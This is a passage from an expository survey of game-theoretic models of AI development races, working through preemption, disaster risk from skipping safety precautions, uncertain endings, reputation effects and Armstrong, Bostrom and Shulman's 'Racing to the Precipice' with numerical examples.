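Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, combined this kind of rivalry with uncertainty about the technology. In their main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows.

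### Launching before the rival does

Sometimes the technology already exists and firms only have to decide when to adopt it. *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981) describes this choice for two firms that could adopt a cost-saving innovation. Waiting can make adoption cheaper, but the firm that goes first takes profits from the other. Economists call this a *preemption game* because each firm would like to wait but also wants to move just before its rival.

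Suppose two developers have similar systems that get more reliable with each month of testing. Launching first in month 2 is worth nothing, and each further month of testing adds 1 point, up to 10 in month 12. Launching second is worth 4. If both wait and launch together in month 12, each gets 7. But one developer could launch alone in month 11 and get 9. The other can foresee this and would rather launch in month 10, for 8 points, than come second. The same reasoning makes the launch earlier and earlier until month 6, when launching first is worth 4, the same as launching second, so neither developer has a reason to go earlier.

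Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) showed in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* that the threat of preemption equalizes the gains of two firms, although this need not hold with more than two. Preemption resembles unraveling because a firm's plan to adopt at one date gives its rival a reason to adopt earlier. But unraveling in the repeated prisoner's dilemma continues back to the first round, while preemption stops once going first no longer has an advantage.

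Preemption may also never begin. If launching together in month 12 gave each developer 9.5 points, neither would give that up for the 9 points from launching alone in month 11. Fudenberg and Tirole found that waiting together until late is an equilibrium if the gain from preempting is small enough. They contrasted this with Reinganum's result that firms always adopt at different times if they commit to their dates in advance.

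A decisive prize makes preemption worse in two ways. If coming second is worth nothing, the launch moves up to month 2, when the system is so unreliable that going first is worth nothing either. Waiting together also becomes less attractive, because two developers that tie can each expect only half the value of an indivisible prize. In the example, each expects 5 points from launching together in month 12, compared with 9 from launching alone a month earlier. All this assumes that each developer knows how far the other has got. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) drops that assumption.

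### An AI race with a risk of disaster

Rushing costs money in the patent models. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an AI race in which rushing saves money but can end in disaster. Two developers each need W rounds of careful work to reach "AI supremacy" in some field and win a prize, B. In every round they also divide a market worth b in proportion to their speed. Safety precautions cost c per round. A developer that skips them works s times as fast, but if it always skips them, it has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its earnings. Skipping them half the time halves the risk. A developer caught skipping them earns nothing that round. The main example uses a prize of 10,000, a market of 4, a safety cost of 1 and a speed advantage of 1.5.

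Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whichever strategy earns more per round, so the developers in their model don't reason backward from the finish. A developer can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safely and then copy its rival's previous move.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the market. Over 100 rounds it is worth 100 points a round, compared with 4 from the market. A developer that rushes alone wins the whole prize in two thirds of the time, which comes to 150 points a round before allowing for disasters. Leaving out the market and the safety cost, the model gives a developer these payoffs per round:

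| Risk of disaster if it always rushes | Both hold back | It rushes alone | Both rush | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 37.5 | 0 |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 22.5 | 0 |
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 15 | 0 |

At a risk of 20%, rushing is better for both developers. At 50%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 70%, the game is a stag hunt, because a developer earns 50 points if both show restraint and 45 if it alone rushes. Rushing still spreads at 70% because it earns more on average against an even mix of careful and reckless rivals (about 34 points, compared with 25 for restraint). At 80%, restraint earns more against the same mix.

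Han and colleagues found that developers do better if all hold back than if all rush when p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% in the example. But restraint spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between these limits, all developers end up rushing, although they would do better if they all held back. With five developers instead of two, the upper limit rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include one that rushes and wins.

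Copying the rival's last move doesn't help in a short race, because losing half a step in the first round is still enough to lose the prize. Han and colleagues' two limits are therefore the same whether or not careful developers retaliate. Restraint can also collapse without anyone reasoning backward from a known end.

A long race is closer to an ordinary repeated game. Spread over a million rounds, the prize adds only 0.01 points a round, so payoffs depend mostly on what developers earn in the market. Retaliation lowers the rusher's payoff in almost every round. If nobody is monitoring the developers, restraint with retaliation spreads once the risk of disaster exceeds 25%, while unconditional restraint needs a risk of about 64%. At any risk below 50%, developers would earn more if they all rushed than if they all showed restraint. Han and colleagues therefore conclude that developers in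 long races can be too cautious, and that policy should then encourage risk-taking.

Two assumptions weaken that conclusion. The payoff formula assigns no risk of disaster to the retaliating developer, even after it starts rushing. If that developer ran the same risk as its rival, the 25% would rise to 50%, and retaliation would no longer sustain restraint in cases where the developers earn more when both rush. The model also measures social welfare by the developers' average earnings. People outside the race who would suffer from a disaster might not accept a 30% chance of one in exchange for a faster finish.

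Han and colleagues also conclude that regulators need to know whether a race is short or long, but not exactly when it will end. The 2020 published version, *To Regulate or Not*, adds that believing in a race can have consequences that make it real. A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), places the developers in networks where some have far more influence than others, and again finds that the best behavior for the group depends on the length of the race.

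### Followers who rush instead of giving up

Fernández Domingos and Han based their experiment with Safe and Unsafe development on this model and used the same market payoffs. Among its 338 participants, those who had fallen behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, and those ahead less often. This is the reverse of the patent races, where the follower stops and the leader works harder. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis. The experiment did not support either of its two preregistered hypotheses, that participants would respond to the level of risk and to their own taste for risk.

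The rules of the experiment explain much of the difference. Participants couldn't quit. In each round, a player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while a player who chose Safe earned only 1 and 0.6. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone certain to lose earned more points by choosing Unsafe and ran no risk. Someone slightly behind could also hope to catch up.

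Fernández Domingos and Han also added a strategy to the model that starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival. When the maximum risk of a setback is 10% or 60%, this strategy and always choosing Unsafe are the equilibrium strategies, so both players rush throughout. At 90%, the only equilibrium strategy is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. The prize and the random ending are the same in all three cases, so a race for a decisive prize need not lead players to rush if rushing is dangerous enough to the winner.

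Whether a follower gives up or rushes depends largely on who bears the consequences of rushing. In the patent races, the follower pays for every step, so it quits once it has no chance of taking the lead. A developer that is far behind in AI may save money by skipping safety tests, and an accident may mostly hurt other people. It then has little reason to slow down, and the leader can't relax either if the follower might still leapfrog it.

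The follower is most likely to surrender when effort is expensive, the leader can see and respond to a sprint, and finishing second brings no reward. Unraveling is most likely when a small lead is enough to win the prize, the danger of rushing is too low to deter either side, and the rivals are level or close enough that the follower can overtake before the leader can respond. If a theft or a published breakthrough lets a distant follower draw level, both sides may therefore start to rush in a race that was nearly over.

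## Uncertain endings and random stopping

Backward induction has to start from a known last round. The players in the RAND experiment knew it would be round 100, and the firms in the patent races could count the steps to the finish. Suppose instead that two developers play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and every round has a 10% chance of being the last. Whether they are in round 10 or round 100, there is a 90% chance of another, so they never reach a round in which both are sure they have no future payoffs to lose.

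The chance that the race ends in the current round, given that it has not ended yet, is the *hazard rate*, h. If h stays constant, a developer can expect (1 − h)/h further rounds after this one, which is nine at a hazard of 10% and one at a hazard of 50%. Against a rival with a trigger strategy, a developer that rushes gains T − R now and loses R − P in each later round. It therefore does at least as well by holding back if

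T − R ≤ (R − P)(1 − h)/h.

Restraint can last if h is at most (R − P)/(T − P). This limit is 50% with the standard payoffs, where T − R and R − P are both 2, and about 68% with the values in Gan's two-country model.

*Refundable Deposits* (2026) derives the same boundary for every prisoner's dilemma by rescaling the payoffs so that joint rushing is worth 0 and rushing alone is worth 1. Joint restraint then has a value between 0 and 1, here 0.5, and can last only if that value is at least as large as the hazard h. No other threat could sustain it at a higher hazard, because a trigger strategy already holds the rival to the lowest payoff anyone can force on it. Above 50%, the developers could still take turns rushing. In the original payoffs, the developer holding back gives up 1 point now for a chance to gain 4 in the next round, which is worth doing up to a hazard of 75%.

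Impatience has the same effect as a risk of ending. As Benoit and Krishna explain, the discount factor in an infinitely repeated game can stand for the probability that the game continues. If developers are impatient and the game might also end, the discount factor for impatience is multiplied by the probability of continuing. Developers who value next round's points at 90% of this round's can tolerate a hazard of only 44%.

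A low hazard makes restraint possible, but rushing in every round is still an equilibrium. The developers may also disagree about the hazard. Suppose B estimates it at 40% and doesn't know A's estimate. If A is willing to hold back, B gains 1 point over the whole race by holding back too. If A thinks the end is near and rushes at once, B loses 1 point by having held back in the first round. B therefore needs to be at least 50% confident that A is willing to hold back. At a hazard of 20%, the potential gain rises to 6 points, so 14% confidence is enough.

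But A faces the same problem, so each developer's choice also depends on how confident it thinks the other is. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2014) works out which beliefs of this kind allow an equilibrium in trigger strategies. In a real race, developers would have to estimate h from forecasts, and rivals can easily disagree about those.

### Adding a prize

So far, the end of the race has brought nothing but an end to the payoffs. Now suppose that one developer also wins a prize, V, when the race ends. Each has an even chance of winning it, unless one of them rushes alone in the deciding round, which raises that developer's chance by a. The current round is the deciding one with probability h, so rushing alone adds haV to a developer's expected payoff. In later rounds, both developers will be holding back or both will be rushing, and the odds are even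 either way. The condition for restraint becomes

(T − R) + haV ≤ (R − P)(1 − h)/h.

Suppose a is 0.2, so that a lone rusher wins 70% of the time instead of 50%. With a prize of 100 and a hazard of 30%, a developer gains 2 + 6 = 8 points by rushing and loses about 4.7 in later rounds, so restraint fails. Without the prize, restraint could last at the same hazard. The second column below gives the highest hazard at which joint restraint can last.

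| Prize | Highest hazard if the edge lasts one round | Highest hazard if the edge lasts to the finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 23% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 3.1% | 0.1% |

In the second column, a prize 100 times as large cuts the tolerable hazard to about a tenth, not a hundredth. Lowering the hazard helps in two ways: it makes the current round less likely to decide the prize, and it adds more later rounds in which the rival can retaliate. For large prizes, the limit is therefore close to the square root of (R − P)/(aV). (Taking turns survives slightly higher hazards here too, up to 30% with a prize of 100.)

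The third column applies if a developer that rushes once keeps its lead until the end, as in a race where progress accumulates. Rushing then adds aV no matter when the race ends, so that term doesn't depend on the hazard. The tolerable hazard is inversely proportional to the prize. With a prize of 10,000, restraint holds only if the developers expect the race to last about a thousand rounds.

Suppose the developers in the example compete for a prize of 100 under the stopping rule from Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, with a hazard of 20% from round 5 onward and none before. A developer that rushes alone in the deciding round is certain to win. Even if the advantage from rushing alone lasts only one round, joint restraint can survive a hazard of at most 16%, so it can't last from round 5 onward. If the developers expect to rush from then on, they also have no reason to hold back in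 the first four rounds, even though none of those rounds can be the last.

The formula leaves out any disaster that would hurt both developers. It therefore includes only two of the three sources of pressure to race that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes. Those two are impatience and the contest for the prize, and the third is each developer's disregard for the harm that a shared disaster would do to others.

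### The length of a round

Better monitoring shortens rounds, because rivals can detect and answer rushing sooner. Its effect on restraint isn't obvious. If the response time falls by half, the race is about half as likely to end before the rival can respond. But a developer also earns half as much per round, so the prize is worth twice as many rounds of ordinary payoffs.

The failed case above has a hazard of 30% per round. If a round lasts a month and the developers become able to respond in half a month, the hazard per round falls to about 16%, and the prize of 100 becomes 200 in the new units. A developer then gains about 8.5 by rushing, slightly more than before, but loses about 10.2 because the rival's retaliation covers more than twice as many rounds. Restraint becomes possible, although the race is just as likely to end within the month.

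When the prize is large, cutting the response time to a quarter roughly doubles the monthly hazard that the developers can tolerate. This assumes that an undetected sprint gives the same edge regardless of its length. If a shorter sprint gives a smaller edge, faster detection helps more. If the edge lasts to the finish, faster detection helps only by keeping the edge small, because the retaliation and the prize both double when measured in the new, shorter rounds.

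Secrecy has the opposite effect, because a developer that can't see its rival's progress takes longer to notice a breach. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

None of this helps if the developers know the exact end and the last round has only one equilibrium. Dividing the final year into 365 rounds instead of 12 just gives the induction more steps. But Benoit and Krishna show that in a game lasting a fixed year, players who can respond often enough can sustain almost any reasonable outcome, provided they have something to lose at the end. That loss can be tiny, because the gain from cheating for a single round shrinks toward zero as rounds get shorter. A decisive prize, however, is worth just as much whether the final sprint lasts a day or a month, so the loss that deters the sprint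 has to be large.

### Deadlines and rising hazards

An uncertain end prevents unraveling only if the race could always continue. Suppose each round has a 5% chance of being the last, but everyone knows that the race can't go past round 200. The developers have only about a 1 in 27,000 chance of reaching that round. But if they do, it is certain to be the last, so backward induction can start there and restraint unravels back to the first round. With the same 5% chance and no deadline, the developers could sustain restraint throughout the race.

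The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this argument to the philosopher Gregory Kavka in 1983, with a more mathematical version by John Carroll. Its example is a shopkeeper who can't make more than one sale a second and won't live a thousand years. He and a customer can therefore be sure that they will never do business more than a trillion times. If they reason backward from that limit, they will cheat each other today.

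In *Indefinitely repeated games*, Becker and Cudd (1990) replied that Carroll had modeled such games as finite games of uncertain length, which reduce to finite games. They proposed a model in which players know only the probability of each further round. Under a constant hazard, that probability never reaches zero, so the model falsely but harmlessly implies that the shopkeeper and his customer have some chance, however small, of still trading in a thousand years.

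The developers also seem to have little reason to follow the induction when the deadline is at round 200. At the start, a perfectly timed betrayal in the last round adds less than 0.0001 points to an expected total of about 60. A player who settles for a nearly optimal strategy, as in Radner's epsilon equilibrium, would ignore so small a gain. A deadline only a few rounds away would be harder to ignore.

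Restraint can also unravel without any deadline. Suppose the hazard is 5% in the first round, rises by five percentage points a round to 90% and stays there. The race might always continue, but once the hazard is 90%, a developer can expect only about 0.1 further rounds. No threat or promise about those rounds can make up for losing even 1 payoff point now, so both developers rush, and backward induction can start from there. Becker and Cudd pointed out that this only requires the hazard to become and remain high enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that each player must also be able to calculate exactly when that point comes and be sure that the other has done the same.

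Whether a rising hazard causes unraveling depends on the payoffs as well as on time. In an example by Benoit and Krishna, the chance of another round declines toward 50% but never reaches it. Each player gets 2 from joint restraint, 0 from joint rushing and −3 from holding back alone. If rushing alone yields 5, the only equilibrium is to rush in every round. If it yields 4 and the chance of another round declines slowly enough, the players can sustain full restraint. A 50% chance of continuing provides one expected future round of restraint, worth 2. That is enough to offset a gain of 4 − 2 = 2 from rushing alone, but a gain of 5 − 2 = 3 would require one and a half expected rounds.

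The chance of another round can decline so slowly that the players will almost certainly never reach the point where it is too low to support restraint. In one version of the example, the chance starts at 99.5% and takes about 160 rounds to fall below 60%, the minimum needed for restraint when rushing alone has a payoff of 5. The players have less than one chance in a billion billion of getting that far, but backward induction from that point still leads them to rush in the first round.

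Temporary increases in the hazard do less damage. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, describes a result by Baye and Jansen for games in which players learn before each round how likely the game is to continue. The players hold back when the game is likely to continue and rush when it is unlikely to, and they don't punish each other for rushing in those rounds.

For example, suppose that nine rounds in ten of a race are calm, with a 5% chance that the race ends in that round, and one in ten, at random, brings an alarm that raises the chance to 60%. The prize is worth 100 points, and the edge from rushing lasts one round. In an alarm round, a developer gains 14 points by rushing and loses about 7 in later rounds, so both developers rush. In a calm round, the gain is 3 and the loss about 16, so both hold back. If the race continues after an alarm, they return to restraint.

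This requires the rivals to agree on what counts as an alarm. Otherwise, a developer could mistake its rival's justified sprint for a breach and end the arrangement, or declare its own alarms to cheat whenever it liked.

### Continuation chances that shrink toward zero

Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, studied races in which another round is always possible but its probability falls toward zero. If the only choices are rushing and restraint, restraint unravels, because rushing always brings at least some fixed gain and the chance of another round eventually becomes too small for any punishment to outweigh that gain.

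The result can change if developers can slow down by any amount. Suppose slowing down by x raises the rival's payoff by x and lowers the developer's own payoff by x². If the developer slows down by 0.1, the rival gains 0.1 and the developer loses 0.01. If it slows down by 0.01, the rival gains 0.01 and the developer loses only 0.0001. As the slowdown gets smaller, the developer's loss shrinks much faster than the rival's gain, so even a small chance that the rival will return the favor can be enough to make slowing down worthwhile.

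Suppose the chance of a second round is one in 10, the chance of a third after that is one in 100, then one in 1,000, and so on. The developers could slow down by 0.01 in the first round, 0.001 in the second and 0.0001 in the third. Each developer loses 0.0001 by slowing down in the first round. In return, it has a one in 10 chance of gaining 0.001 from the other's slowdown in the second round. That chance is worth 0.0001 on average, which equals the loss. The expected gain equals the loss in every later round too.

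The squaring limits how fast the chances can fall. If δₜ is the chance that the game reaches round t, given that it reached the previous round, restraint can survive only if the infinite sum of 2⁻ᵗ ln δₜ is finite. Bernheim and Dasgupta call such a decline slow, but the chance can fall tenfold every round, as in the example. It falls too fast if the number of zeros doubles each round, from one in 10 to one in 100, one in 10,000 and one in 100 million.

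The favors in the example are almost worthless, but they can support outcomes worth much more. Benoit and Krishna consider a long ordinary game followed by an ending of this kind. The players now have something to lose at the end, and if the game is long enough, this small threat can sustain nearly any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. The theorem requires payoffs that change smoothly with the players' choices, and a single-round equilibrium that is worse for both players than some other outcome.

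A decisive prize can violate the smoothness requirement. If the leader takes everything, however small its lead, a developer can turn an even chance of winning into a certainty by withdrawing even a tiny slowdown. The temptation to withdraw it then no longer shrinks as the slowdown gets smaller. The theorem is more likely to apply if luck plays a large part and slightly more effort raises the odds of winning only slightly.

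### When the rivals know the end but not what the other knows

In a finite race, the induction also requires the length to be common knowledge, a much stronger condition than each rival knowing it. Suppose the length is drawn at random from 10 rounds upward, with each length 90% as likely as the one before. Rival A privately learns whether it is "10 or 11", "12 or 13" and so on, while rival B privately learns whether it is "10", "11 or 12", "13 or 14" and so on. Both know how the hints work, but neither sees the other's.

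Suppose the game lasts 11 rounds, and A has the hint "10 or 11" while B has "11 or 12". Each plans to hold back until it knows that the current round is the last, or until the other rushes. In round 10, A thinks there is a 53% chance that the game is in its last round. If it is, B knows this and will rush, so A would get 0 by holding back and 1 by rushing. If there is a round 11, B will still plan to hold back in it, because B thinks there may be a round 12. A could then get 3 points by holding back in round 10 and 5 by rushing alone in round 11, a total of 8. Rushing in round 10 would bring 5 and then 1, a total of 6. On average, holding back in round 10 is worth about 3.8 points and rushing about 3.4.

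By the same comparison, restraint is the better choice in every earlier round. Both developers hold back for ten rounds, and A rushes alone in the eleventh. If both had heard a public announcement that the race would last 11 rounds, they would have rushed from the start.

A knows the race can't go past round 11. But as far as A knows, B may think it could last 12 rounds. If it did last 12, A would have the hint "12 or 13", so a B who thinks this must also allow for A considering 13 possible. Each further layer of belief adds another round. Both developers know an upper limit, but no upper limit is common knowledge between them, so Kavka's argument doesn't apply.

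This plan can still fail if the prize is large. Suppose that rushing alone in the last round again raises a developer's chance of winning by 0.2. A would then be slightly more likely to have a rival rush alone in the last round than to do so itself. The plan works with a prize of up to 30, but with a larger prize, A would do better to rush in round 9.

Abraham Neyman showed that very little uncertainty about the length of a long game can be enough to sustain cooperation. In an early version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the players always know the number of rounds to within one. With probability 1 − ε, they know it exactly, and this knowledge is *mutual* to a depth of ε times the number of rounds. Mutual knowledge of depth two means that both players know the length and both know that both know it. The actual length must also stay extremely close to its average. Under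 these conditions, an equilibrium can approximate any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. In the published version, *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999), the players know the length to within plus or minus a fixed number of rounds, K.

In a game of about 1,000 rounds with ε at 1%, the players have a 99% chance of knowing the exact length, and each knows that the other knows it, and so on, for about ten levels. Backward induction would need 999 levels to reach the first round, so ten levels take it back only about ten rounds from the end.

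Players don't need to know the game's length so precisely, either. *Privately Observed Time Horizons in Repeated Games* (Renault, 1997) assumes only that each player knows an upper limit on the length and thinks the opponent may be overestimating the length. If enough rounds remain and the players are patient, they can sustain any outcome that both prefer to an equilibrium of the single-round game.

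Salmi gives each of two partners a private deadline, and the game ends when the first deadline arrives. If the deadlines are independent, a partner with two rounds left thinks the other probably expects to continue for longer. It therefore cooperates once more so that the other will still cooperate in the final round. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by a fixed amount and raises the partner's by a larger one. If these amounts are 1 and 2, trigger strategies work as long as the chance of the game ending in a given round is at most 50%. The limit would be the same if neither partner knew its deadline.

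Cooperation is harder when the players are likely to share a deadline. With the same payoffs, simple trigger strategies fail once the probability of a shared deadline reaches one third. Salmi proves that cooperation is still possible at any probability below 100%, but the players have to choose at random between cooperating and defecting as the end approaches. Each round of cooperation is then evidence that the partner's deadline may be later, which makes it worth cooperating a little longer.

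In a variant, a single event ends the game for both players, and each has some probability of having learned the date. By Salmi's equations, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, players who know the date start to randomize 6 rounds before the last one if each was 90% likely to know it, 12 rounds before at 99%, and 18 rounds before at 99.9%. In a game of a thousand rounds, even a 0.1% chance that the partner is unaware can therefore preserve nearly all cooperation. In a race with a dozen rounds left, players who were each 99% likely to know the date would, under this strategy, defect from the start.

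Salmi concludes that an organization can preserve more teamwork by telling its members privately that a project is ending than by announcing it publicly. The benefit may disappear if the players learn each other's deadlines over time, because the uncertain phase then gets longer and cooperation ends early. This could easily happen in a race where all the rivals can see the finish as they get close to it.

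## How doubt about a rival can sustain restraint

Private doubts about a deadline can keep two developers cooperating, as they do with Salmi's partners. Doubt about the rival can have the same effect even if the deadline is common knowledge. Backward induction starts from the certainty that the rival will rush in the last round. A developer lacks that certainty if it sees even a small chance that its rival is the sort that would not rush, and a self-interested rival can benefit from the doubt by behaving like that sort.

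### A small chance of a reciprocator

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) worked out how much restraint such a doubt can produce in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. In their model, two players, here developers A and B, know exactly how many rounds they will play. B thinks A is almost certainly self-interested but allows a small chance, say 5%, that A can only play *tit-for-tat*, which means holding back in the first round and then copying B's previous move. This strategy had just won a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

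Suppose the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a self-interested A is deciding whether to rush against a B that has been holding back. A tit-for-tat player would never do that, so rushing would reveal to B that A is self-interested. A would earn at most 5 points in that round. Backward induction would then apply, and both would rush until the end, earning 1 point each per round.

If A keeps imitating tit-for-tat, B remains unsure whether A really plays it. B can always hold back until A rushes, and rush from then on. Compared with earning 1 point a round, B loses at most 1 point with this plan if A is self-interested, and gains 2 points in every remaining round if A really plays tit-for-tat. If B puts the chance of this at 5%, B can expect to gain at least 0.1 points per remaining round, minus 1 point. A player of tit-for-tat never ends up more than 5 points behind its opponent, so a self-interested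 A that imitates the strategy can expect almost as many points as B. The benefit of imitation grows with the number of rounds left, while the gain from rushing does not, so A keeps imitating tit-for-tat if the game is long enough.

Kreps and colleagues' formulas imply that, with these payoffs and a 5% doubt, A behaves exactly like tit-for-tat as long as more than 122 rounds remain. There are at most 650 rounds in which either developer rushes. Neither figure depends on the length of the game, so rushing could take up most of a game of 1,000 rounds but less than 0.1% of a game of a million. Nobody rushes before the last 123 rounds in any equilibrium for which no other equilibrium is better for one developer and at least as good for the other.

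These limits are loose. If B were certain that A played tit-for-tat, B would rush only in the last round, but in an example that Kreps and colleagues give, their formula still allows for rushing in the last ten. They did not describe the final rounds in full because the equilibrium there is very complicated. (Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, later tested the model in the laboratory.)

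Restraint can last even if B knows that A is self-interested, provided A isn't sure that B knows. A will imitate tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling B, and B will pretend to be fooled because it earns more that way. The same thing happens if A knows that B knows, but B isn't sure that A does. Kreps and colleagues found that further layers of this kind don't change the result, so restraint until near the end can be rational as long as A's self-interest is not common knowledge.

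Doubt may not sustain restraint if it concerns a rival's payoffs rather than whether the rival is committed to tit-for-tat. For example, A might prefer joint restraint to rushing alone, as in a stag hunt, while B is known to have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. B will then rush in the last round, and A will rush too, even if it values joint restraint, because it gains nothing by holding back alone. By backward induction, both developers rush in every earlier round as well.

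If each developer thinks the other might have stag-hunt payoffs, they can both hold back until the last few rounds, but rushing from the start remains an equilibrium. An executive who would pause if everybody else did, as Hassabis and Amodei said they would, gives rivals a reason for this kind of doubt, though it does less to sustain restraint than a reputation for always answering restraint with restraint would.

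### How many rounds the doubt needs

A simpler example shows how a prize affects restraint. Unlike the proof of Kreps and colleagues' theorem, it takes the rival's behavior as given. Suppose n rounds are left, including the current one. With probability p, the rival plays a trigger strategy and would hold back even in the last round. Otherwise, the rival rushes now and in every later round.

A developer can rush now, or it can hold back until the last round and rush then, unless the rival rushes first. Against a trigger strategy, both plans include one round of rushing alone, but waiting also brings n − 1 rounds of joint restraint in place of joint rushing, for a gain of R − P each time. Against any other rival, waiting costs P − S in the current round. Waiting is at least as good if

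n ≥ 1 + (1 − p)(P − S) / (p(R − P)).

With the standard payoffs and p at 5%, this comes to 10.5, so the developer should wait if 11 or more rounds remain.

Now add a prize, V, and let a single unanswered rush raise a developer's chance of winning it by a, with the advantage lasting to the finish. Against a trigger strategy this changes nothing, since the developer gets its unanswered rush sooner or later under either plan. But a developer that holds back against a rival that rushes now hands over the advantage. The cost of that mistake rises from P − S to P − S + aV. With a at 0.2, the developer needs at least this many rounds:

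| Chance that the rival reciprocates | No prize | Prize of 100 | Prize of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51 | 1,041 | 9,951 |
| 5% | 11 | 201 | 1,911 |
| 20% | 3 | 43 | 403 |
| 50% | 2 | 12 | 102 |

In a race with monthly rounds and a year left, a 5% chance that the rival reciprocates would be enough to sustain a developer's restraint if there were no prize. With a prize of 100, the developer would have to put that chance at 49%, and with a prize of 1,000, at 90%. It would then have to trust the rival almost completely, rather than merely doubt that the rival is selfish.

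The example is pessimistic in assuming that every self-interested rival rushes at once. Kreps and colleagues argue that such a rival may prefer to imitate a reciprocator. But imitation is worthwhile only if the rival can benefit from it later. In their model, players add up their payoffs round by round and carry no lead forward, so their guarantee does not extend to a race in which one unanswered rush can decide who wins the prize.

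### Other kinds of unusual rival

Tit-for-tat is a convenient assumption because it leads to restraint. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, asked what happens if players suspect each other of having a different fixed habit. They call self-interested players "sane" and players with a fixed habit "crazy". In their simpler result, each player has a small chance of being crazy. A crazy player follows an agreed pattern as long as everyone else has, and otherwise reverts to the equilibrium of the single-round game.

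Any pattern that gives every player more than the single-round equilibrium can then last through most of a long enough game. If a sane player breaks the pattern, the others conclude that it is sane, and everyone returns to the single-round equilibrium. If the pattern is joint restraint in the prisoner's dilemma, the crazy player uses a trigger strategy. With a 5% chance of craziness on each side, Fudenberg and Maskin's inequality implies that sane developers hold back whenever at least 50 rounds remain.

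The pattern could also be much worse for one or both developers. In every five rounds, A might rush alone in three and both might hold back in two. A would then average 4.2 points a round and B only 1.2, which B would accept because the alternative is 1 point a round. Or both developers might rush in nine rounds out of ten and gain almost nothing from cooperating. In these cases, the same inequality requires about 500 rounds instead of 50, because a player who gains only 0.2 points a round has little to lose by breaking the pattern.

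Fudenberg and Maskin proved a stronger result for two players, in which the crazy player punishes a rival that leaves the pattern near the end. This removes the starting point for backward induction. However small the chance of craziness, the right habit for the crazy player can sustain any average payoffs above what each player could secure against a hostile opponent. In some games, this includes payoffs that are worse for both players than those from a single round.

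We can therefore predict very little from doubt about a rival until we specify what the rival might be. Fudenberg and Maskin accept that one can defend a particular outcome by arguing that the habit behind it is plausible. Tit-for-tat is easier to defend than a habit of rushing three times in five. But a government may instead suspect its rival of wanting supremacy regardless of the consequences, and that suspicion doesn't encourage restraint.

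In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance a technology at the same speed until each stops for good. As long as either firm continues, a disaster could strike and end both firms' profits. The danger is high enough that each firm wants to stop if its rival does. A firm will therefore stop when it learns that its rival has stopped, but the news takes a random time to arrive. Each firm suspects its rival may be a type that never stops.

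In one of their examples, racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. Call that unit a year, and suppose each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. What happens depends on the average time it takes to notice that a rival has stopped:

- Above about 28 months, the firms may stop together at once or race until disaster strikes. Both are equilibria.
- Between about 7 and 28 months, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
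- Below about 7 months, stopping first is worth the risk, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

Faster detection does harm in the middle range because it gives firms a reason to wait. If a firm can soon find out whether its rival has stopped, it would rather keep going until it knows than stop at the agreed time and risk being the only one to do so. If both reason this way, neither stops. Detection must be faster still before a firm gains by stopping first and letting the other follow.

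Only deep distrust produces this result. In the same example, if a firm sees more than about a 12% chance that its rival is rational, there is always some equilibrium in which rational firms stop, however slowly or quickly news arrives. At 50%, with an average detection time of 7 months, two rational firms have less than a 1% chance of racing forever. But firms in this example keep their profits when they stop, and a rival that continues only erodes those profits. If stopping first meant losing everything, a firm would need to be much surer that its rival was rational.

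### Knowing how close the rival is

A developer can also be sure of its rival's motives but unsure of its progress. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that this kind of ignorance can make a race safer. In their model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety always wins. The winner's technology works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

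Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, which is close to the idea of a decisive prize. The range µ shows how much capability matters compared with cutting corners, since a team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping all safety. For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

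| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.4, if the leader chose a safety level of 50%, the other team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 10%. That would give it almost a 10% chance of success, which is better than losing and getting nothing. So the leader cuts its safety to 40%. The other team could now catch up only by dropping all safety, which would guarantee a disaster, so it has no reason to try. With a lead of 0.1 the leader's safety falls to 10%, and with a lead of 1 or more it can be fully safe.

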